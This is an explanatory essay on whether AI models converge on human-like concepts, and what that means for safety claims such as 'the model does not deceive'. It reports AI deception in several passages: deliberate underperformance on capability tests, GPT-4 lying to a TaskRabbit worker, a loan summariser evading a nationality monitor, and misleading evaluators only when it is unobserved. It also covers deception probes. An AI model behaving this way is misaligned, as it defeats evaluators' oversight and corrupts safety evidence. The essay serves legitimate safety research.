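# Do AI Models and Humans Share Concepts? Representational Convergence as a Basis for Safety Vocabulary

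## Safety claims, human words and what models represent

Developers, regulators and outside testers describe the safety of AI systems in ordinary human words. They say that a model does not deceive, avoids harm, or has no goals of its own. This safety vocabulary consists of words that people developed to describe people. Whether the words also describe anything inside a trained model is an open question. One argument that they do starts from evidence, found across many AI systems, that separately trained models often develop similar internal descriptions of the same things. If models share concepts with one another and with people, a human word such as "deceive" may name something real in the model.

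Many other test results depend on the claim "this model does not deceive its evaluators" (the people who test it, usually before release). If a model can recognise a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge and fail it on purpose, a low score doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a model that successfully deceived its evaluators could lead to intolerable outcomes in many categories of risk. It also describes an early example of deception, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by pretending to have a vision impairment. Both "deceive" and "pretending" are among the human words at issue.

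Claims of this kind increasingly form part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The definition they quote requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Safety cases rely on human vocabulary to be comprehensible, because a regulator has to be able to follow the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Suppose the objective is that a model will not help anyone make a chemical weapon. The evidence is a set of low test scores, and the scope is release through a monitored service. The argument is that a model with such scores lacks the ability, which holds only if the model was not hiding what it could do.

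Full safety cases for the most advanced models are still an ambition. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).

### Why "deceive" refers to more than behaviour

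Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. By that definition, a model that makes a false statement is strategically deceptive only if it also has something that works like a belief about what the evaluator will conclude and something that works like a goal.

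Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators with its body and cannot do otherwise. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then go and play in the garden, having learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. One way to tell whether the dog is more like the poker player is to change what its owner believes. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining, it is probably repeating a trick that used to work.

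AI systems raise the same doubt. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor at all. The summaries could read the same either way, so determining whether this was strategic deception requires more evidence about what produced them.

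### Representations, features, probes and latents

A representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes internally for an input. As Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, each number gives the activity of one artificial neuron, and researchers usually look at one layer of the network at a time. In a language model, the vector for "dog" is close to the vectors for "pet" and "furry" and far from the vector for "molasses".

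A feature is a direction or pattern in these representations that responds to one recognisable property. A well-known example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think even this label risks misleading people. They argue that the unit overlaps with what people mean by sentiment but probably differs from it in systematic ways that nobody has worked out. They would give it a new name as a reminder of that difference.

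Researchers often look for a chosen property by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the property from a model's representations. *AgentDecept* (2026) used one to look for falsification by AI agents. The probe scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With false alarms limited to 2% of neutral turns, however, it caught 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The agents were Gemini models, but the researchers replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's representations. The probe therefore detected something that a second model computes when it processes a record of falsification. This is useful to an auditor, but it does not directly measure the first model's intentions.

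A probe can have an excellent score and still be named after the wrong concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes fit on cases where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In every such case the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so the data cannot show which of the two the probe detects. Only when the task prescribes a lie do the two readings give opposite labels, and their scores must then add up to exactly one. The same probe that scored 0.1 as a detector of truth would score 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

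A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, and the model's ontology is the whole set of concepts it uses to do so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates both terms with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A person watching the video has a latent for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The AI might instead have a latent for every point in space, each recording what is there. These ontologies are different, but translating between them is easy, because one can search the points for the diamond and then see which human description fits its location.

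### Three comparisons

Discussions of shared concepts often run together three separate comparisons.

One comparison is between two models. Their vectors are not directly comparable, because the numbers in each refer to different neurons. Researchers instead feed both networks the same inputs and check whether the same items end up close together, for instance whether "dog" is nearer to "cat" than to "jellyfish" in both. Representational similarity is how alike two systems' representations of the same inputs are.

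Comparing models with humans requires evidence about humans too. Agreement among models does not provide it, because two models could learn the same quirks from the same web pages and both differ from every human reader. Hewitt and colleagues picture human concepts and machine concepts as two partly overlapping circles. They expect that even the concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would turn out to differ on careful inspection.

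People tend to skip the last comparison, between a human concept and the word in a safety claim. The two may not match even if the model's concepts are exactly like ours, because "deceive" covers several human concepts. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe deception as an attempt to mislead with untrue information. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that a study might define it as systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate. A model that misled its evaluators using only carefully chosen true statements would not be deceptive by Summerfield and colleagues' wording. It would be deceptive for Smith and colleagues, and also for Gupta and colleagues if it did so regularly. A model whose muddled answers regularly confused its evaluators would meet only the definition Gupta and colleagues suggest.

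This variety shows up in measurements too. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single deception probe improved detection by 0.032 on the 0-to-1 scale, while choosing a suitable probe for each type of deception in hindsight could have improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. A safety case would similarly have to specify which kind of deception it means, or readers could mistake a true statement about one kind for a statement about all of them.

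### The argument from convergence

Convergence means that separately trained systems develop more similar representations as they grow more capable. The argument from convergence to the claim about evaluators has four steps.

1. **Models share representations with one another.** If every training run produced its own private set of concepts, evaluators would have to work out the meaning of "deceive" afresh for each new model.
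2. **Models share representations with people.** Otherwise the models might agree on concepts for which there is no human word.
3. **The sharing covers the concepts that safety words name.** Similar representations of dogs and jellyfish do not settle this, because deception depends on beliefs and goals, which no photograph shows directly. The easiest case for a detector would be a single feature that has to be active whenever a model deceives. Smith and colleagues say that such a feature might not exist, and by default they expect the simpler kinds of deception to run on separate, special-purpose mechanisms.
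4. **The sharing lasts as systems become more capable and developers optimise them harder.** The diamond was easy to find in a list of points in space. Christiano and colleagues describe how the translation could become more complicated if an AI's model of the world were built from molecules, then atoms, then fields.

Optimisation makes the last step harder. Christiano and colleagues imagine training an AI to answer questions about the diamond, using only situations that people can judge with confidence. One possible result is an AI that translates the contents of its latents into human terms. Another is an AI that works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. Both answer every training question correctly, but they give different answers when a search for plans that look good finds one that fools the camera, which is when the answer matters most. Success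 on cases that people can check is therefore weak evidence about a system that can produce cases people can't check.

The three main views of convergence differ on which parts of this argument they support. Some researchers hold that convergence reflects the structure of the world, a view best known as the Platonic representation hypothesis and put more mathematically in the theory of natural latents. They accept that models share representations and expect people to share them too, and the sharing to last, but they still have to show that deception is part of that structure. Researchers who attribute convergence to shared data and training accept that models are similar to each other, and much of the similarity to people, but doubt that either will last once systems learn from something other than human text and images. Others hold that capable systems form concepts humans lack, and the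 chess program AlphaZero is a standard example. They can accept a good deal of overlap today but doubt that it is complete or that it will last once systems outperform humans.

### Claims that do not depend on shared concepts

The truth of a claim purely about outcomes does not depend on what concepts the model has. For example, people can check the claim "In 10,000 test runs the model never sent a file outside the test environment" without finding the concept of a file in the model's representations, as long as they agree on what counts as sending a file and the logs are accurate.

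Gupta and colleagues sort the evidence on such questions by the claims it can support. Behavioural evidence concerns what a model does, functional evidence concerns what that behaviour causes, and causal-mechanistic evidence concerns why the model behaves that way. They think behavioural evidence can justify monitoring or further investigation. But they would treat a claim worded in terms of intent as unsupported without causal-mechanistic evidence, which requires experiments that change a suspected cause and test other explanations.

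Some work tries to keep human words while relying on behaviour alone. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) asks a model a long question about a chain of links, then a shorter, easier one that depends on the same missing link. It treats the second answer as the model's belief and checks whether the first conflicts with it. *Trilemma* (2026) defends words like "deceive" because they help with prediction. An observer who attributes a goal to an agent halfway through a task can forecast the rest much better. The paper makes no claim about mental states. Smith and colleagues take a similar approach to belief, and add that a system could fit such a description without containing an easily accessible representation that matches it.

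*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a choice between weakening the definition of deception until it no longer involves psychological states and looking inside models for states that function as beliefs and intentions. A safety case that defines deception only by outcomes doesn't need the argument from convergence, but one that makes claims about what a model believes, intends or represents needs either that argument or other evidence that the human word fits.

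The weaker definition makes the claim about evaluators much less informative. Evaluators can count how often a model misled them in tests where they later learned the truth, but they usually want to know whether it would mislead them when they could not find out. A model that could tell these situations apart might mislead them only when they could not find out.

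## The view that models converge on the structure of the world

The best-known explanation of convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training objective and data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Here, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and events in the world cast them. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that vision and language models resemble each other "because they're both shadows of the same world". For example, a photograph of a dog in a park and a caption describing it have a common cause, so a vision model and a language model that both learn enough about that cause should end up with similar representations.

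"Reality" here means only the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, or how probable each combination of events is. Similarity between vision models and language models is especially useful evidence for the hypothesis. Two vision models trained on the same photographs could become more alike just by learning the quirks of that collection, but a model trained only on text can't learn those quirks.

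### Comparing models by their nearest neighbours

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns how similar a model's representations of them are. Huh and colleagues use the inner product, K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, where f(x) is the model's vector for input x. The inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Doing this for every pair of inputs produces a table of similarities. Researchers can then compare two models' tables instead of their vectors, which may have different numbers of entries.

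The mutual nearest-neighbour score is a simple way to make that comparison. For each item, one lists its k nearest neighbours in each model, leaving out the item itself. The item's score is the number of neighbours that appear on both lists, divided by k. The score for the two models is the average over all items.

Suppose two models represent five animals as arrows of equal length. The smaller the angle between two arrows, the larger their inner product, so the nearest neighbours are the animals at the closest angles. With k = 2, the calculation looks like this:

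| Animal | Angle in model A | Two nearest in A | Angle in model B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0° | wolf, cat | 20° | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | 10° | dog, cat | 0° | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | 25° | wolf, dog | 30° | dog, goldfish | 1 of 2 |
| Goldfish | 60° | jellyfish, cat | 55° | cat, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Jellyfish | 80° | goldfish, cat | 100° | goldfish, cat | 2 of 2 |

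The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. The main disagreement is about the goldfish, which is closest to the jellyfish in model A and to the household pets in model B. The score doesn't reflect how far away the neighbours are or what order they come in, so the dog counts as a perfect match even though its nearest neighbour is the wolf in one model and the cat in the other. Random lists would score 0.5 on average, because there are only four other animals to choose from, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. With 1,000 items and k = 10, they would score only about 0.01.

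Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment, which compares the whole table of similarities, and found only a very weak trend. They argue that such a measure is too strict, because the exact similarity a model assigns to an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. The choice of measure affects the conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a later recalibration preserved the upward trend in neighbour-based scores but removed most of it from measures of the whole table.

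### The two main experiments

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 dataset. They measured the similarity of two models' representations by how much the models agreed on each image's 10 nearest neighbors. They grouped the models by how many of 19 other visual tasks each could solve, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another's.

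This result does not fully separate the effect of ability from that of training data. Forty-nine of the 78 models were small networks, each trained on a different image collection, some of them synthetic. Some weak models may have differed from one another because they had learned from very different images.

The other experiment compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, fed the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and again used k = 10. They compared the layers of each pair of models and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

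However, the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. On average, an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. That is well above the score of about 0.01 expected from random lists, although choosing the best pair of layers would also raise a chance score somewhat. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity hidden by noise or poor similarity with major differences left to explain.

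Part of the gap may come from the captions, which leave out most of what is in a picture. When Huh and colleagues used a language model to summarise detailed image descriptions at several lengths, longer summaries produced higher scores. But this also means the score depends on how closely the text duplicates the image. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contained very similar information by design, whereas most data has features that are hard to translate.

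Huh and colleagues also found that language models more similar to a leading vision model, DINOv2, did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. They had predicted this, reasoning that a more accurate model of reality should help with many tasks. The correlation does not show that the similarity caused the better results, because larger models trained on more data could become more similar to DINOv2 and do better on the tests for separate reasons.

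### Model stitching

Neighbour scores show whether two models arrange the same items in similar ways. Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's representations. Researchers cut two trained networks at some layer, connect the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small new layer, and train only that new layer. In the simplest version, it can rotate, stretch and shift the vectors but do little else. If the combined network still performs well, the early layers must supply information in a form close to what the later layers need.

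Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched a vision model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, to one trained on Places-365, and the combined model still performed well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. Researchers later stitched a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combination could caption images and answer questions about them. Others connected an encoder trained in English to a decoder trained in French without training a connecting layer.

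These results are in some ways more persuasive than a score of 0.16, because they concern what the models can do. But stitching is also an easier test to pass, because a stitched network can perform well on a task if the two models share the information the task requires, even if they differ in everything else.

### Three reasons models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence, which could all operate at once.

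One proposed reason for convergence is the number of tasks models have to do. Every task rules out some representations. A model that only has to tell cats from cars could do it by detecting wheels, but that would not help it tell cats from dogs or judge how far away a cat is. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them, so two models that can do many tasks have fewer ways to differ. Training a language model to predict text already trains it on a great variety of tasks.

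Another reason models may converge is capacity. Suppose one representation is best for a given training objective. Two small models may both be unable to express it and learn different approximations. Two larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to get close to the best representation and therefore to each other.

Models under these two pressures could still differ, because a very large model could produce the right outputs in many unnecessarily complicated ways. The remaining cause of convergence is a bias toward simple solutions. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data even without an explicit penalty for complexity. Huh and colleagues propose that this bias grows stronger with model size, which would further reduce the range of solutions that models find.

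None of this guarantees that the common endpoint is a model of the world, because networks trained on a large enough body of fiction would be under the same three pressures. Huh and colleagues add that as a dataset grows, doing well on it comes closer to doing well on the process that generated it. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, object that the three pressures explain why shared structure might increase but not why there is any to begin with.

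### From co-occurrence to events in the world

To explain what models might be converging on, Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument about an idealised world. It runs as follows:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events. A sensor turns each event into an observation, such as an image or a sentence.
2. Some observations tend to occur close together in time. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell pairs that occurred close together from pairs picked at random.
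3. The learner gives each observation a vector. At the optimum, the inner product of two vectors equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. It is zero if they co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. If they co-occur ten times as often, it is log 10, or about 2.3.
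4. Each sensor maps events one to one, so that every event has exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either. Two images then co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two matching sentences.
5. The image learner and the text learner therefore arrive at the same table of values, apart from a constant, and it is also the table for the events themselves.

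This conclusion is much stronger than the experimental results. Two ideal learners in this world would rank every item's neighbours identically by inner product and so score 1. The proof covers only certain contrastive learners and requires the co-occurrence probabilities to be smooth enough. Most language models learn by predicting the next word, although Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive learners learn co-occurrence too.

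The one-to-one assumption is the weakest part of the argument, and Huh and colleagues say that it doesn't hold for sensors that lose information or add randomness. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. Words may never capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see what picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The researchers suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information and their capacity allows.

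The assumption is especially doubtful for deception. As with the loan-summarising model, a plan to deceive and a habit can produce the same text, and a model that learns only from such text cannot learn to distinguish them. Other data, such as records of what people later admitted, might make this possible, but the proof does not show that it would.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure but reject the Platonic reading of it. They separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate: that a shared structure exists, that it is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is growing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. One of their counterexamples is the word for "dragon", which is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, even though there are no dragons to cause this. *The Concept of Representation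 in ML* (2026) describes a more modest reading, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. That reading can accommodate dragons, since people telling stories generate the sentences about them. It also allows that models may be converging on how people write rather than on what the writing is about.

### Evidence since 2024

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a system that translates one model's embeddings into another's without paired examples. Its training data consisted of a million passages embedded by one model and a different million embedded by the other. Vec2vec is trained to produce vectors that are indistinguishable, as a group, from the target model's own. It is also trained to recover the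 original vector when a translation is translated back, and to preserve the similarities between passages.

Jha and colleagues then tested whether each translated vector was closest to the target model's vector for the same passage, among 8,192 candidates. For pairs of models built on different underlying networks, it was closest in 82% to 100% of cases, compared with about zero without translation. Such a high match rate would hardly be possible unless the models arranged passages in similar ways overall, so it is better evidence of shared structure than a modest neighbour score.

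The result comes from translators trained and tested on passages from the same set of questions and Wikipedia-based answers. On medical records, the same translators found the right match in only 1% to 60% of cases for these model pairs. Translation into the space of CLIP, a model trained partly on images, succeeded at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Their version of the hypothesis covers only models with the same training objective and type of data.

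**Molecules and materials.** *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. As the materials models became better at predicting energy, their representations became more similar to those of the best-performing model. Some of the 59 models take a molecule as a string of characters, and others take the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. The representations of these two types were more similar to each other than those of any vision and language models in Huh and colleagues' study, which used a related neighbour-based measure. This fits the theory well, because for the small molecules in this test the string contains most of the information in the atomic positions, so the two kinds of input correspond almost one to one.

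Edamadaka and colleagues got a very different result for large, complex molecules unlike the materials most of the three-dimensional models had learned from. Nearly all the models did poorly on these molecules, yet their representations were very similar and lacked the same important information. High similarity can therefore be a sign that models are failing in the same way.

Other work on materials is divided. Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, described atoms in seven models by their relation to a common set of anchor atoms and found a consistent organisation across all seven. Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tried to reconstruct each of four models' representations from those of each other model. On a scale where 0 is perfect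 reconstruction and 1 typically means failure, the average error was 0.66 with a single linear map and 0.37 with separate maps for each neighbourhood. They concluded that each model encodes chemistry in its own way. Both findings can be true, because two models can place the same atoms near each other while each also encodes much that the other does not.

Astronomy allows a similar test because several telescopes can observe the same galaxy. *The Platonic Universe* reports that similarity between models of galaxy data generally increased with model capacity.

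A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. Li, Ma and colleagues trained predictors for five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and moving a rope, in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026). The predictors shared one design but received their visual input from different pretrained vision models, which stayed fixed. Li and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score to compare each predictor with a strong reference predictor throughout training.

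Predictors that used two other transformer-based vision models, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to the reference on most tasks. Their similarity usually fell when training began and then often rose again as they learned the task, so they did not simply inherit it from the vision models. With longer training, it sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off.

The predictor that used ResNet, an older convolutional design, remained dissimilar throughout. In the maze task, it had the lowest similarity score even though it succeeded in 76% of trials, slightly more often than three of the predictors that used larger versions of the reference's vision model. On that task at least, models reached similar ability with quite different representations. The ResNet predictor was the weakest on most tasks, so its dissimilarity there could be due to limited capability.

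Li and colleagues also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. In the maze, the stitched models succeeded in 72% to 90% of trials. In a harder task that involved getting past a wall, success ranged from 0% to 64%, and the two lowest rates (0% and 2%) both came from models that used MAE's predictor for the early layers. The study provides some evidence that learning to predict the same environment makes models more alike. But the predictors had the same architecture and training data, so it provides little evidence about systems developed independently.

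### What the hypothesis implies about humans

The Platonic representation hypothesis is a claim about neural networks, but Huh and colleagues suggest that it extends to people, since brains and networks both have to extract structure from images, text and sounds. They briefly cite studies that found similarities between networks and brains, and others in which people and models agreed about which images look alike. They do not extend their mathematical argument to human learning.

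"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares models with people most directly on colour. It derives one arrangement of colours from how often pixel colours appear near each other in photographs, and two more from language models' representations of 20 colour words. All three roughly match a standard colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to the human eye. The language models' match is striking, since they have only processed text, but colour is a favourable case because it has a physical basis, shows up in photographs and has common words.

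Huh and colleagues also mention that human-like representations could result from developers' choices rather than the structure of the world. Developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, and they may favour methods that do so. This could produce human-like models even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Even if models converge on the structure of the world, they will share human concepts only where those concepts follow the same structure. Ramidi and Scharp give an example that goes back to John Locke. Someone warms one hand, cools the other and then puts both in water at room temperature. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. A model could represent the water's temperature perfectly without having any concept that matches those feelings.

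A concept that involves beliefs and intentions, such as "deceive", is harder still. Huh and colleagues' closest example is the sentence about believing in freedom of speech, which they present as an objection that a more nuanced version of the hypothesis would have to answer.

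## The argument from natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed a more mathematical version of the view that minds converge on the structure of the world. His natural abstraction hypothesis, described on the LessWrong forum's page *Natural Abstraction*, holds that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away from it, so a short summary can contain nearly everything that matters at a distance. It also holds that the concepts people ordinarily use are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of minds will learn approximately the same ones. If this is true of the concepts behind safety words, an AI could share them even if nobody had tried to make it resemble a person.

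The hypothesis faces a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised in the 1970s. Two theories can make the same predictions and have completely different inner structures. Suppose two thermometers hang in one room. One observer assumes that the room has a temperature that each thermometer measures with a small error. Another has only learned how often each pair of readings occurs. Both can assign the same probability to every pair, so we cannot tell from their predictions which one has the concept of room temperature. Similarly, an AI could predict as well as people do without using any of their concepts.

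In practice, concepts often carry over from one mind to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Huh and colleagues' evidence that neural networks converge, but their own question is when a concept is guaranteed to carry over.

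### When one model must contain another's concept

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph or one system at two times. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, which Wentworth and Lorell call agreement on observables. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, and the two latent variables may be completely different.

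A latent L mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once L is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

For example, someone who knows a room's exact temperature learns nothing more about the reading on one of two thermometers there by looking at the other. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate, because a good model should explain why the parts of the world it covers are related.

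A latent is redundant if X₁ alone is enough to work it out, and so is X₂ alone:

H(L | X₁) = 0 and H(L | X₂) = 0

Here H(L | X₁), the entropy of L given X₁, is the uncertainty about L that remains once X₁ is known. It is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which one can tell from any small patch of a picture of the bicycle. A latent is natural if it both mediates and is redundant.

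Their central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant latent. If Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ and the bicycle's colour is redundant across them, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the colour.

Bob's latent must settle the bicycle's colour. Suppose it left open whether the bicycle is red or blue. Each patch shows the colour, and mediation makes the patches independent once Bob's latent is known, so there would be some chance that the first patch is red and the second is blue. This is impossible because the bicycle has only one colour.

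The theorem also covers cases where the conditions hold only approximately. The uncertainty about the redundant latent after learning the mediator is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. The mediation error is the information X₁ and X₂ still share after learning the mediator. Each redundancy error is the uncertainty about the redundant latent after seeing X₁ or X₂ alone.

Translation is guaranteed if Alice's latent is natural, because a natural latent is redundant and a redundant latent is a function of any mediator Bob might use. For the converse, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could equally use X₂. A guarantee has to cover both choices, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which makes it redundant. Therefore, if her latent mediates, translation is guaranteed if and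 only if her latent is natural.

This argument does not need the one-to-one assumption in Huh and colleagues' proof. X₁ and X₂ can each leave out most of what happened, as long as each contains enough to recover the latent. The argument also does not depend on how the agents learned, but it does require them to agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.

### Coins and gases

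In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because once Carol knows it, neither batch gives her any further information about the other. The first batch's median is approximately redundant, because she can read it directly from that batch and nearly always guess it from the second.

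Her guess is unreliable only if the coin is almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips shows the bias to within about 0.03, so she is unsure only when the bias is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53, about 6% of the possibilities. In those cases, the median is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty. Averaged over all possible biases, her uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. Since the mediation error is zero, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own median with no error.

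Neither the bias nor the median is a very good natural latent in this example. Nobody can recover the exact bias from 1,000 flips. The median is too crude to mediate between the batches, because even if Carol already knows that most flips were heads, she can still infer from 900 heads in one batch that the other has about 900.

Temperature is a better candidate. If X₁ and X₂ are the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the chunks, because once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one gives almost no information about the motion in the other.

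In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) explains why this should not depend on who observes the gas. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, an observer can predict the motion only from the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the container. Even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty, so the same limit would apply to it.

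Many pairs of observables X₁ and X₂ have no interesting natural latent. An exact one exists only if the same value can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that value. Researchers have to establish case by case whether a human concept meets this standard, even approximately.

### What the guarantee leaves open

If a person's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of the AI's latents, but the AI's latents need not be functions of the person's. For example, the AI's latent might record the velocity of every molecule in one chunk of gas. Anyone with that record could calculate the temperature, but nobody could reconstruct the record from the temperature. The theorem therefore allows an AI to have any number of concepts that people lack. Translation works both ways only if the AI's latent is also natural over the same two parts of the world.

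This limits the safety claims the theorem could support. The theorem might help an evaluator determine whether a model's representations contain enough information to tell when a particular kind of deception is happening. It would not help show that a model has no dangerous goals, because that claim also covers goals for which people have no concept.

The guarantee that a human concept is a function of the AI's latents is also weaker than it may sound. Bob is allowed to use the raw data X₁ as his latent, and then the theorem implies only that the human concept can be computed from the data, which was true before Bob built a model. The function might also be far too complicated for a linear probe. In *The Plan*, Wentworth lists the question of which representations are natural as one of the next problems to solve. He thinks the theory of natural latents has much more to offer on which information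 a system needs to pass around than on the form that information takes.

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal, intuitive argument that capable systems will represent natural latents explicitly, but they have not proved it. Any mediator contains at least as much information as a natural latent, so a system that has to make predictions through a narrow channel has a reason to keep the natural latent and discard the rest. Any redundant latent can also be worked out from the natural one, so a system whose reasoning has to survive the loss of any single input has a reason to track the natural latent.

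The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, though only about X₁ and X₂. A very capable AI might predict even these much better than a person could. To apply the theorem, one would then have to show that the human concept is still redundant according to the AI's predictions. A concept that seemed redundant only because people had missed some exceptions would not meet this condition.

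### The error in a related proof

The theory has a deterministic and a stochastic form, which differ in how strict the redundancy condition is. In the deterministic form, described above, X₁ and X₂ must each remove nearly all uncertainty about the latent. The stochastic form, used in an earlier version of *Natural Latents* from March 2025, requires only that someone who has seen either variable learns nothing more about the latent from the other. They may still be unsure of its value after seeing both.

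*$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) illustrates the difference with a coin that carries a label giving its exact bias. Someone tosses the coin 200 times and then another 200. The two counts of heads are about equally good for estimating the label, so the label is approximately a stochastic natural latent, even though neither count reveals it exactly. The label's first binary digit shows roughly whether the coin favours heads. One can usually guess that digit from either count, as deterministic redundancy requires. However, like Carol's median, the digit discards most of the information that made the two counts independent. Making a latent certain enough can therefore make it a worse mediator, and it was unclear whether one could always do this without making it much worse.

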